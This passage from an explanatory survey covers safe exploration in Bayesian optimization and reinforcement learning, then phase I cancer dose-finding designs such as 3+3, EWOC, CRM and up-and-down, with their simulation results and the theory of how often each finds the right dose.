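If the true maximum slope in the first example is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the score can fall from 0.6 to zero within 2 units. The learner still certifies everything up to 3 units away, so it may try an unsafe setting between 2 and 3. Assuming a steeper slope is safer but can prevent the learner from exploring at all. If settings are one unit apart and the learner assumes a slope of 0.7, it can certify only settings within 0.86 units, so it never leaves the starting setting, even if all the others are safe.

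Trials can't fully settle which slope to assume, because they measure the slope only among certified settings. A sudden drop just outside those settings would not show up in the data.

SafeOpt's guarantee also requires a limit, B, on how irregular the score is overall, which helps determine how many standard deviations the bounds must allow for. The formula of Sui and colleagues is very cautious. In round ten, with a 5 percent chance of error, it gives more than 200 standard deviations even if the data carry only one unit of information. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a much less cautious formula that depends more heavily on B. With a typical measurement error of 0.1 and the same amount of information, it gives about 1.9 standard deviations if B is 1 and about 10.9 if B is 10. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that setting B too high makes the learner overly cautious, while setting it too low may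 lead to unsafe trials.

According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), all known implementations of this kind of algorithm replaced the proved bounds with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed value of 2. In simulations, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler and Menn, 2024) found that the true score can fall well outside the bounds these rules give, even in fairly easy problems, and that setting B too low led to significant safety violations. The 2025 paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice as long as they depend on B.

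Fiedler and Menn's alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings using only a limit on the slope and a limit on measurement error. If a reading is 0.65 and can be wrong by at most 0.05, the learner assumes the true value is at least 0.6. The Gaussian process affects which certified setting the learner tries, but an error in it can't make an unsafe setting count as safe. LoSBO still needs a correct slope limit, which is about as hard to find as B, according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). That paper instead estimates B from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

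Rules of thumb sometimes work. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports no violations by a SafeOpt-type algorithm in simulations with 100 runs per experiment. But values that work on one machine may not suit another. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says it is still unclear how to choose the model's settings for a truly unknown function.

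### Starting from a simulator or an earlier policy

Recent methods for robots start with more information than a few safe settings. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) begin with a complete but cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions), which they train in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the safety penalties so far to a cautious estimate of the penalties from taking that action and then following the starting policy to the end. If the total would exceed the limit, SOOPER switches to the starting policy.

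They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a spot behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward it earned with the original policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout learning. The guarantee assumes that the simulator's errors stay within a known bound and that the original policy is safe for every car consistent with that bound. The limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, so it is weaker than a limit on every step.

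*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a simulator or earlier data. Its algorithm generates many possible models of the car and accepts a new policy only if the policy meets the cost limit in all of them. In tests on a real race car, the algorithm stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction caused higher costs.

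Vignola and colleagues note that safe policies may form separate regions, and guarantee a nearly optimal policy only within the part connected to the starting policies. Wendl and colleagues compare their learner with the best policy that meets the cost limit, without requiring such a connection. SOOPER can switch policies partway through a run, so it can try the beginning of a policy before it can certify all of it, much as GoSafe does.

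A simulator could also help SafeOpt directly. In the turbine example, it would only need to identify one safe setting near 14, and SafeOpt could then explore the second interval from there. But the safety of the first trial at that setting would depend entirely on the simulator being right, because no trial in the first interval could check its prediction.

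## Raising the dose in cancer trials three patients at a time

A phase I cancer trial, usually the first test of a new drug in people, also starts from a setting its designers believe is safe and works outwards. Unlike an engineer tuning a drone, who wants no crashes, the doctors expect some patients to have serious side effects. Traditional chemotherapy tends to work better and do more harm at higher doses, so a dose that harmed nobody would probably do little against the cancer. For this reason, as Bartroff and Lai explain in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (2010), these trials enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers. The patients typically have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments.

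The trial's purpose is to choose a dose for phase II, which tests whether the drug works. Side effects appear within weeks, but it takes months or years to see whether patients live longer. Doctors have therefore traditionally chosen the dose from side effects alone, assuming that the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective.

### What counts as too toxic

Before a trial starts, its protocol defines the dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), the side effects severe enough to count against a dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe a 1999 trial of the drug R115777. Its DLTs were the most severe blood disorders, and other severe side effects except hair loss, nausea and vomiting, if they appeared within three weeks and the drug might have caused them.

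Doctors can't always tell whether the drug, the cancer or another medicine caused an event. According to *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (Hather and Mackey, 2018), doctors count any listed event for which they can't rule out the drug as the cause.

The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose at which an agreed share of patients would have a DLT. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual target share at 20 to 33 percent. Designers choose a lower target if the DLTs are life-threatening and a higher one if patients recover from them.

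### The 3+3 rule

The most familiar way to look for the MTD is the 3+3 rule, which Hather and Mackey set out in full:

1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose and wait for the results, usually for three to six weeks.
2. If none has a DLT, treat three new patients at the next dose up.
3. If one has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. If none of these has a DLT, move up.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, never use that dose again, and go back down one level.
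5. If only three patients have received the lower dose, treat three more. Declare it the MTD if at most one of its six patients has had a DLT. Otherwise, go down again.

Burnett and colleagues give the example of a stomach cancer trial by Park and colleagues, which combined a fixed dose of docetaxel with increasing doses of 5-fluorouracil (5-FU). At 250 mg/m² of 5-FU a day, none of three patients had a DLT. At 500, one of the first three did, but none of the next three did. At 750, two of three patients had DLTs, so Park and colleagues stopped the trial and recommended 500.

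The 3+3 rule requires far less evidence than the clinic's rule in the first example, which required 29 patients without harm. At 95 percent confidence, three patients without a DLT are compatible with a true DLT rate as high as 63 percent, and one DLT among six patients with a rate as high as 58 percent. The rule also lets doctors try a dose before they have any data on it, as long as the dose below has passed. It avoids the clinic's deadlock by limiting harm through small groups and quick stopping, but its results are unreliable.

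### How often the rule finds the right dose

If a dose has a DLT rate of p, the chance that it passes and the trial moves up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance of no DLTs among three patients. The second is the chance of one DLT among the first three and none among the next three.

Suppose a trial has four doses with true DLT rates of 10, 20, 30 and 45 percent, and the target is 30 percent, so the third dose is the correct answer. The table shows how often the trial would declare each dose the MTD, first under a simplified rule that accepts the dose below the first failure, and then under the full rule, which requires six patients at the MTD.

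| True DLT rate | Chance of passing | Declared MTD, simplified rule | Declared MTD, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 26% | 28% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% | 34% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 45% | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| No dose accepted | – | 9% | 10% |

The simplified rule picks the correct dose in about 24 percent of trials and a lower dose, or none, in about 68 percent. The six-patient check makes the result slightly more cautious.

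The main reason is that the trial must pass every dose on the way up, and bad luck at any of them can end it. Even the correct dose fails about half the time, and the trial never returns to a dose that has failed. Smaller steps make this worse. Adding doses with DLT rates of 15 and 25 percent lowers the chance that the trial reaches the 30 percent dose from 64 to 31 percent.

### Who bears the error

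Under the full rule, this trial treats about 14 patients on average, of whom about nine receive the two lowest doses and about three have a DLT. The patients on the low doses run less risk of a DLT, but their dose may be too weak to help, and the trial may be their last chance of a response. Bartroff and Lai cite a 1991 review by Von Hoff and Turner, which found that phase I trials had low response rates and gave substantial numbers of patients doses that later proved too weak.

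The error can also affect later patients. *A New Approach to Designing Phase I-II Cancer Trials for Cytotoxic Chemotherapies* (Bartroff, Lai and Narasimhan, 2014) points out that phase II trials normally give every patient the estimated MTD and ignore the uncertainty in the estimate. If that dose is too low, a useful drug may appear not to work, and its developers may abandon it.

The estimate can also be too high. Hather and Mackey calculate the worst case, in which the lower doses never cause DLTs and every dose above a certain point has the same excessive DLT rate. If a rate of 25 percent is unacceptable, the 3+3 rule has a 57 percent chance of choosing an unacceptable dose. If the limit is 35 percent, that chance is 35 percent. The rule therefore tends to stop early when toxicity rises gradually, but gives weak protection when it rises suddenly.

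### Capping the chance of an overdose

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, uses the results from every dose so far. Its statistical model assumes that the DLT rate rises with the dose along a smooth curve. Before the trial, the designers assign a probability to each value of the MTD they consider possible, and the model updates these probabilities after each result. The next patient gets the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD is within a fixed limit, such as 25 percent. This limit applies to the chance that the dose is above the MTD, not the chance that the patient has a DLT.

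In a colon cancer trial of 5-FU, the designers considered every MTD from 140 to 425 mg/m² equally likely and planned to give the first patient 140. They treated the risk at 140 as unrelated to the MTD, so in their model the first patient's result provides no information about the MTD. If that patient has no DLT, a quarter of the possible MTDs still lie below 211, so a 25 percent cap gives the second patient 211.

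| Cap on the chance of exceeding the MTD | Second patient's dose | Weight of an overdose relative to an equally large underdose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 169 mg/m² | 9 |
| 25% | about 211 mg/m² | 3 |
| 50% | about 283 mg/m² | 1 |

The last column follows from a result that Tighiouart and Rogatko explain. A cap of α minimises the expected error in the dose when overdoses are weighted (1 − α)/α times as heavily as underdoses. A low cap therefore protects the next patient but keeps more patients on weak doses if the true MTD is high.

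Many trials start with a low cap and raise it as uncertainty shrinks. Tighiouart and Rogatko summarise simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which trials with a rising cap approached the MTD faster than trials with a fixed one. Both versions overdosed fewer patients than the continual reassessment method (CRM), which doses each patient at the current best estimate of the MTD.

In the R115777 trial, the cap rose from 30 to 50 percent. The designers had allowed for an MTD from 60 to 600 mg/m². After 33 patients, the model's recommended dose for the next patient was 328 mg/m², but its 95 percent interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536 mg/m².

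The cap is only as reliable as the model behind it. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of another drug, ABR-217620, with a target DLT rate of 20 percent. The model adjusted each dose for the patient's level of a particular antibody, but not for the type of cancer. The overall DLT rate was 15 percent, which hid two problems. Four of the 11 patients with kidney cancer (36 percent) had DLTs, which was above the target. Only two of the 28 patients with lung or pancreatic cancer did, and this group's doses turned out to be too low.

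### The patient being treated and the patients to come

EWOC chooses each dose as if the next patient were the last. But that patient's result also affects how well doctors can treat everyone afterwards, and a slightly different dose might be more informative. Bartroff and Lai call the duty to the patient being treated "individual ethics" and the duty to later patients "collective ethics". Their 2010 paper combines the two in one quantity to minimise:

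[expected loss from each patient's dose, added up over the trial] + [expected loss from the error in the final MTD estimate]

In principle, dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the last patient, whose dose is the easiest to choose because it affects only that patient and the final estimate. For the patient before, it compares possible doses by adding that patient's expected loss to the expected loss afterwards, allowing for both a DLT and no DLT. It then repeats this step back to the first patient. With 24 patients, however, more than 8 million sequences of results could precede the last dose, and each requires its own choice of dose.

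Bartroff and Lai therefore use an approximation called rollout. For each possible dose, a computer simulates the rest of the trial, assuming all later patients receive EWOC doses. The current patient gets the dose with the lowest average total loss. They also tested a much faster hybrid, which moves each EWOC dose about a tenth of the way towards the dose that is best for estimating how steeply toxicity rises with dose.

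They simulated 2,000 trials of each design, using the 5-FU example with 24 patients, a target DLT rate of one in three and a 25 percent cap for EWOC. An overdose counted three times as much as an equally large underdose.

| Design | Total loss | Patients with a DLT | Patients given more than the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.81 | 27.7% | 29.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| EWOC | 1.13 | 26.2% | 19.7% |
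| CRM | 1.65 | 36.4% | 62.7% |
| 3+3 with 10 doses | 1.87 | 17.1% | 0.9% |
| 3+3 with 20 doses | 2.19 | 14.1% | 0.8% |

Rollout reduced the total loss by 28 percent compared with EWOC, and the hybrid achieved about two-thirds of that reduction. But rollout also overdosed about two more patients in a trial of 24. Bartroff and Lai infer from the lower total loss that its overdoses were smaller. Rollout, EWOC and the ten-dose 3+3 rule differed too little in the accuracy of their final MTD estimates for the simulation to separate them. The measured gain therefore came mostly from treating patients in the trial closer to the MTD, not from finding a better dose for phase II.

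The loss measure also favours EWOC, which minimises it for each patient, whereas CRM treats overdoses and underdoses alike. The 3+3 rule has no stated target, and Hather and Mackey cite research suggesting that it tends to settle on doses with DLT rates of 19 to 29 percent. Some of its loss in this comparison comes from settling below a rate of one in three.

All the model-based designs do worse if the initial assumptions are too optimistic. In a second simulation, the true MTD was about 183 mg/m², near the bottom of the assumed range. With a 25 percent cap, the second patient would receive 211 mg/m², which is already above the MTD. EWOC gave 46 percent of patients more than the MTD, and rollout gave 39 percent more than the MTD. Replacing the first quarter of the rollout trial with a cautious stage similar to 3+3 lowered rollout's figure to 33 percent and also reduced the total loss.

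Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, propose a simpler method that looks only one patient ahead. It minimises

[expected loss of the current patient] + λ · [expected loss of the next patient]

where λ sets how much the future counts. It can be more than 1, because the next patient stands for all later ones.

In 10,000 simulated trials of each design, the design with λ = 4 gave 27 percent of patients more than the MTD, compared with 37 percent under a version of EWOC whose cap rises to 50 percent. Its DLT rate was 29.1 percent, compared with 33.5 percent, and its total loss was 6 percent lower. However, about 14 percent of its dose changes went against the latest result, either up after a DLT or down after none. The EWOC version made no such changes in this simulation, but it did so about 4 percent of the time in another,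 where the true MTD was the same in every trial. Raising the dose immediately after a severe reaction may make statistical sense, but it would be hard to justify to the patient who receives the higher dose.

### The case for 3+3

Hather and Mackey say the rule is popular because it is simple, has a track record and requires no model of toxicity. A hospital can apply it without a statistician or special software. They also argue that most simulations are unfair to the rule because they fix all the doses in advance. In practice, investigators often fix only the first dose and choose the size of each later increase based on the side effects seen so far. This flexibility is valuable because animal tests can be poor predictors of human side effects.

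The rule also gives very few patients too high a dose. In the simulation with ten doses, it overdosed fewer than one patient in 100, compared with about 20 in 100 for EWOC. Someone who thinks a trial's first duty is to avoid overdosing its own patients could reasonably accept the weaker doses.

Hospitals also commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the declared MTD before phase II. This can reveal a dose that is too high, because 15 patients at a dose with a 45 percent DLT rate would have about seven DLTs on average. It is much less useful for detecting a dose that is too low, because a low DLT rate at the chosen dose does not show whether patients would have tolerated the next higher one.

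Burnett and colleagues nevertheless call rule-based methods such as 3+3 "seriously flawed", mainly because the rule has no defined target and can select a dose whose DLT rate is far from the intended one. It also uses only the results at the current dose.

*Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* (2024) cites a reanalysis of 22 published 3+3 trials. CRM would have chosen the same MTD as the original trial in 55 percent of them. The figure was 64 percent for the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design, in which doctors compare the DLT rate with limits that statisticians calculate beforehand. The choice of method therefore often affects which dose is selected, but the reanalysis can't show which method was right because nobody knows the true MTDs.

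### How widely trials use it now

The 3+3 rule is becoming less common, although estimates of its use differ. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reports that about 74 percent of phase I cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 used it. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Bhamidipati and colleagues of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024, in which 40 percent used 3+3 and 32 percent used BOIN. The two figures do not measure the speed of the change, because published results describe trials that began years earlier and the second review covers only company-sponsored trials.

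The share of protocols with Bayesian designs rose from 48 to 75 percent over the period, according to OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, which quotes a co-author of that review. These designs, which include BOIN and EWOC, update probabilities as results come in. Riviere and colleagues note that BOIN's use increased after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally endorsed it for finding the MTD in 2021, but that easy-to-use software may also explain the increase. They cite unfamiliarity, missing software and a lack of evidence from real trials as reasons more complex designs remain rare.

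### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

Better methods for finding the MTD help only if the MTD is the dose patients should receive. It is less likely to be the right dose for newer drugs, which act on particular molecules in cancer cells or stimulate the immune system. *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) reports that phase I trials of immunotherapies usually can't identify an MTD, and that higher doses of targeted drugs may add side effects without working better. In Li and colleagues' review, about half the trials that raised the dose never reached an MTD.

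In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to change how companies choose cancer doses, and in August 2024 it published its final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*. The FDA (2024) recommended in its announcement that companies optimise the dose before approval, because otherwise many patients may receive one that they tolerate poorly or that does not give the greatest benefit. Bhamidipati told Targeted Oncology (2025) that fewer than 20 percent of protocols mentioned dose optimisation in 2021, but the vast majority did in 2024.

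Riviere and colleagues explain that trials should now measure how well the drug works as well as its toxicity and, where appropriate, compare two or more doses, preferably by assigning patients at random. Trials should also track milder side effects that persist and serious ones that appear after the first few weeks. A patient may tolerate a month of moderate diarrhoea but not a year of it, and a standard count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) would not show the difference.

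Earlier trials could have collected much of this information without breaking their safety rules. The lower doses had already passed, but a 3+3 trial moves to the next dose after treating three or six patients at each one. Learning more about the lower doses mainly takes more patients and time.

Suppose a lower dose shrinks tumours in 30 percent of patients and the MTD shrinks them in 40 percent. With 30 patients on each dose, the typical chance error in the difference is about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 180 patients per dose, but phase I trials usually have 20 to 30 patients in total. Riviere and colleagues say that the randomised comparison need not be large enough to test effectiveness formally, but a small one can't reliably detect a difference of this size.

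Riviere and colleagues found 491 new designs for choosing a dose in papers from 1990 to 2025. Of these, 199 use both toxicity and effectiveness, but only four use patients' own reports of side effects. Many proposed trials first raise the dose to find a few acceptable candidates, then compare those by assigning patients to them at random. Riviere and colleagues warn that such a trial may discard the best dose before the comparison begins, because its early estimates are imprecise.

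## Why always giving the best-known dose can miss the right one

Doctors who want to treat every trial patient as well as possible can give each one the dose that currently looks closest to the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher turned this idea into a procedure called the continual reassessment method (CRM). No patient receives a dose just because it would be informative, and doctors stop collecting data on any dose that looks second best. The rule therefore restricts learning much as a per-step safety rule does.

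### One number, updated after every patient

O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, explain how the method works. Before the trial, the designers guess the rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at each dose. A common version of the model then assumes

estimated DLT rate of a dose = (initial guess)ᵃ

where a is the only number that the model learns from the results. If a is 1, the guesses stay as they are. A lower value raises all the estimates and a higher value reduces them. After each result, a computer finds the a that best fits all the data so far, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

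Their example is a simulated trial with six doses, 16 patients and a target rate of 20 percent for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). This version can't estimate the parameter *a* until at least one patient has had a DLT and one has not, so the trial began with groups of three. Nobody had a DLT at doses 1 or 2, but two of three patients did at dose 3. The best-fitting value of *a* was then 0.715.

| Dose | Initial guess | Estimate after nine patients | True DLT rate |
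|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 45% |
| 4 | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| 6 | 70% | 78% | 95% |

Dose 2 was closest to the target, so the tenth patient and the remaining six all received it. It was the right dose, and the model's final estimate of its DLT rate was 21 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 39 percent.

The model's estimates were less accurate at the neighbouring doses. The final value of a implies DLT rates of 15 percent at dose 1 and 39 percent at dose 3, but the true rates were 3 and 45 percent. O'Quigley and Conaway accept such errors because the trial only has to find the MTD. They also advise against adding a second adjustable number to improve the fit, because once all patients get the same dose, the results can determine only one such number.

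### When the true curve is flatter than the model

Suppose instead that the true DLT rates were 15 percent at dose 2 and 20 percent at dose 3, which would make dose 3 the MTD. Two or more of the first three patients at dose 3 would still have DLTs in about 10 percent of trials. If two did, and nobody had a DLT at the lower doses, the model would produce the same estimates as before, 15 and 32 percent, and choose dose 2.

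The trial can still recover at this stage, because if the next two patients at dose 2 have no DLTs, a rises enough for the model to recommend dose 3 again. But each further patient usually changes a by less than the one before. If DLTs at dose 2 keep occurring at about their true rate of 15 percent, the model's estimate of the DLT rate at dose 3 stays at 32 percent, because its assumed curve implies that rate. The trial can then stay at dose 2 indefinitely, with data that fit the model.

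### What the theorem rules out

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, prove that this problem extends beyond the CRM. They call a method consistent if, for every curve on which the DLT rate rises with the dose, its estimate of the MTD is certain to become and stay correct as the number of patients grows without limit.

They proved that no design can guarantee, for all such curves, that every patient from some point onwards receives the MTD. A method that always gives the next patient its current estimate of the MTD therefore can't be consistent. If its estimates were certain to become permanently correct for every such curve, every patient after that point would receive the MTD, which no design can guarantee.

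The proof compares two curves that differ at only one dose. In the example, dose 2 has a DLT rate of 15 percent on both curves, while dose 3 has a rate of 32 percent on the steep curve and 20 percent on the flat one. With a target of 20 percent, the MTD is dose 2 on the steep curve and dose 3 on the flat one.

1. Suppose a design always settles on the MTD. On the steep curve, some finite series of results must then lead it to dose 2 with a positive chance that it never leaves.
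2. The same series can occur on the flat curve. It may be less likely, but it is not impossible, because every DLT rate lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent.
3. From then on, all results come from dose 2, which has the same DLT rate on both curves. The design is therefore just as likely to stay there on the flat curve, where dose 2 is wrong.

Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility theorem depends on the same kind of comparison. In their model, a safety rule keeps the learner from choosing the informative option, whereas here always giving the favoured dose is enough to do so.

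A strong enough assumption about the curve removes the problem. If the designers knew that the true rates followed the CRM's formula exactly, they could calculate the rate at dose 3 from the rate at dose 2. Azriel and colleagues note that the theorem's reasoning applies again if the formula has two or more unknown numbers.

### Bad luck that later patients can't correct

Making no assumption about the curve's shape can make the trap worse. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) gives an example with groups of two patients and a target DLT rate of 20 percent. The design estimates each dose's DLT rate from the results at that dose, adjusting the estimates only if they fail to rise with the dose. The first two patients receive dose 1, and neither has a DLT. The next two receive dose 2, and one has a DLT, so the estimate for dose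 2 is 50 percent and the trial returns to dose 1.

Even if the next 100 patients at dose 1 have no DLTs, the estimate for dose 2 stays at 50 percent, 30 points from the target. The estimate for dose 1 is zero, only 20 points away, so the trial never tries dose 2 again. If dose 2 is the true MTD, with a DLT rate of 20 percent, the chance of at least one DLT in its first two patients is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. The CRM is less likely to get stuck this way because good results at a low dose also reduce its estimates for higher doses.

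*The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* states without qualification that the CRM provably converges to the MTD. Shen and O'Quigley proved this in 1996 for a closely related method, but only under restrictive conditions. Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009) explain in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* that the main condition requires a model matching the true DLT rate at any one dose to select the true MTD. The example with the flat curve violates this condition, because a model that matches the true rate at dose 2 selects dose 2 rather than the true MTD.

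Oron and colleagues compared the CRM with an interval design, which repeats a dose while its observed DLT rate is within a range such as 20 to 40 percent, and otherwise moves up or down one dose. They proved that this design finds the MTD if no other dose has a true DLT rate in the range. If several doses do, it may settle on any of them. Of thousands of randomly generated curves, far more satisfied the conditions for the interval design than satisfied Shen and O'Quigley's conditions for the CRM.

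The CRM does offer a weaker guarantee. Designers can choose its initial guesses so that the trial eventually stays within a chosen distance of the target DLT rate, a range Cheung calls the indifference interval. With a range of 14 to 26 percent, the trial in the example could settle on either dose 2 or dose 3, and a doctor who sees little difference between DLT rates of 15 and 20 percent may not mind. This guarantee also applies only in the long run. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) uses similar conditions to choose initial guesses for trials where doctors don't know the full order of the doses by toxicity.

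### Returning to the second-best dose

Azriel and colleagues propose designs that never completely stop testing the neighbouring dose. These designs first find the two adjacent doses whose estimated DLT rates lie on either side of the target. One version, adapted from a 1981 method by Mukerjee, treats patients in pairs, giving one patient the lower dose and the other the higher. It is consistent, but in the long run half the patients don't get the MTD.

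Their own randomised design makes such departures much rarer. The kth time the same two doses bracket the target, the design gives the less promising one with probability 1/k. If the two doses never change, the less promising one goes to about 5 of the first 100 patients, 7 or 8 of the first 1,000 and 14 of the first million. The share of patients who get the MTD approaches 100 percent, and the estimates are still consistent.

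The departures can become rarer but must never stop. If the kth patient received the less promising dose with probability 1/k², only about 1.6 patients on average would receive it, even in an endless trial. The design would therefore eventually settle on one dose, and the theorem would apply again.

Azriel and colleagues found that more frequent departures worked better in trials of realistic size. One version starts by choosing almost evenly between the two doses and raises the favoured dose's share to 90 percent after 100 patients, so about 7 of the first 20 patients would get the other dose. The table shows how often this version, Mukerjee's pairs and the CRM identified the MTD in 10,000 simulated trials each.

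| Curve and target | Patients | CRM | Randomised | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 20% | 20 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| Flat, 20% | 50 | 27% | 33% | 34% |
| Steep, 20% | 20 | 42% | 46% | 46% |
| Steep, 20% | 50 | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| Steep, 30% | 20 | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Steep, 30% | 50 | 65% | 66% | 63% |

The CRM did clearly worse than the other designs on the flat curve, which its model fitted badly, and about as well as they did on the steep curve. On the steep curve with a target of 30 percent, it also gave the MTD to 51 percent of its 50 patients, compared with 42 percent under the randomised design and 37 percent under Mukerjee's.

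### Designs that never settle

Up-and-down designs avoid this problem without a model. The next dose depends only on the last few results and is never more than one step away. According to *Up-and-Down* (Oron and Flournoy, 2024), researchers in hearing and explosives testing developed these designs independently in the 1940s, and the designs remain popular in fields such as anaesthesiology and toxicology.

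One version treats patients in pairs. If neither has a DLT, the next pair gets the next dose up. Otherwise, it gets the next dose down. Moves up and down are equally likely where

(1 − p)² = 1/2

which gives a DLT rate p of about 29 percent. The trial keeps moving around the dose with that rate, and at the end statisticians estimate the MTD from all the results. Unlike the 3+3 rule, it can return to a dose after a bad result.

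The disadvantage is that many patients get the wrong dose. If four doses have DLT rates of 10, 20, 30 and 45 percent, about 35 percent of patients in a long trial would get the dose with the 30 percent rate, and about 25 percent would get the dose with the 45 percent rate.

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, compared a closely related version with the CRM and an interval design. They simulated 2,000 trials of each. Every trial had 25 patients, seven doses, a target of 30 percent and a new random curve.

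| Outcome, as a share of trials | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the MTD | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Gave at least half the patients the MTD | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave fewer patients the MTD than an equal split among doses would | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| More than nine DLTs | 5% | 10% | 3% |

All three designs found the MTD about equally often. The CRM gave more patients the MTD on average, but was also about twice as likely as the up-and-down design to give it to very few patients. With only four doses, all the designs found the MTD in 75 to 78 percent of trials.

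Oron and Hoff traced the CRM's uneven results to the order in which patients arrive. They simulated 1,000 trials with the same 32 patients in different random orders, and the number of patients who received the MTD varied almost as much as it did across trials with different patients. The first few results determine which dose most of the later patients receive. In one set of simulations that started at the MTD, a fifth of the CRM trials moved off that dose immediately and never returned to it.

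Long runs at one dose may not be a sign of success. About half of the simulated CRM trials gave the same dose to five consecutive pairs of patients within the first eight pairs. Oron and Hoff found little evidence that these trials were more likely to be at the right dose than trials that settled later.

### A trial in which half the patients had DLTs

Two CRM trials from the same cancer centre, both published in 2004 with a target DLT rate of 30 percent, went very differently. In a sarcoma trial, 23 of the 27 patients received the same dose, and seven of those 23 had DLTs, the closest possible count to the target.

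In the other trial, for prostate cancer, the first six patients received dose 3 of 6 and had no DLTs. The next four received dose 6, and three had DLTs. The doctors then tried dose 4, where five of six patients had DLTs, and returned to dose 3, where three of six did. In total, 11 of 22 patients had DLTs. The doctors recommended dose 3, but when Oron and Hoff recalculated the model, it selected dose 2, which no patient had received.

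Many CRM trials forbid skipping doses, which would have prevented the jump from dose 3 to dose 6. The case is therefore weak evidence against the CRM in general, but it shows the danger of acting on a best estimate from six patients. In *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, Mozgunov and Jaki (2019) criticise the usual allocation rule for ignoring how uncertain the estimates are, and propose one that weighs accuracy against the number of patients exposed to toxic doses.

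### Good intentions in optimal design

In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) use the name "best intention" for all designs that give each patient the dose currently believed best. They tested such designs in 10,000 simulated trials per setting, with doses on a scale from −1 to 1 and the best dose at 0.

Among trials that aimed for a target response on a straight line and began with one patient at each end of the scale, 1.9 percent were stuck at an end after 100 patients, and the figure was still 1.8 percent after 400. Starting with eight patients instead of two eliminated the problem.

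Finding the dose with the greatest benefit was much harder. The response rises and then falls, so investigators have to estimate how sharply the curve bends. With three starting patients, 11.3 percent of trials were stuck at an end of the scale after 100 patients and 10.9 percent after 400. Many others settled on wrong doses in between. Once the doses cluster, further results provide almost no information about the bend. An investigator who sees the doses converge may recommend the wrong one with unjustified confidence.

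Fedorov and colleagues recommend a design that chooses doses for the information they provide but penalises doses far from the estimated best one. In a version with yes-or-no outcomes and six starting patients, the typical spread of its final estimates fell from 0.12 with 100 patients to 0.06 with 400. Under the best-intention design, the spread fell only from 0.38 to 0.36. Adding random variation around the favoured dose can also restore convergence.

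### What the method's defenders reply

The theorem describes trials that never end, but most phase I trials treat between 10 and 40 patients. Burnett and colleagues note that practical constraints often determine the size of a CRM trial. At 20 patients, every design in Azriel and colleagues' simulations found the MTD about half the time or less, so the theorem's guarantee is a weak reason to choose one design over another.

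O'Quigley and Conaway judge the CRM by its results in small trials. They cite comparisons with an imaginary trial in which doctors learn exactly how much of the drug each patient could tolerate. In the cases studied, a version of the CRM identified the MTD only slightly less often than the imaginary trial did. They also describe a variant that chooses at random between the doses just above and just below the target, so the method's defenders can adopt the same remedy as its critics.

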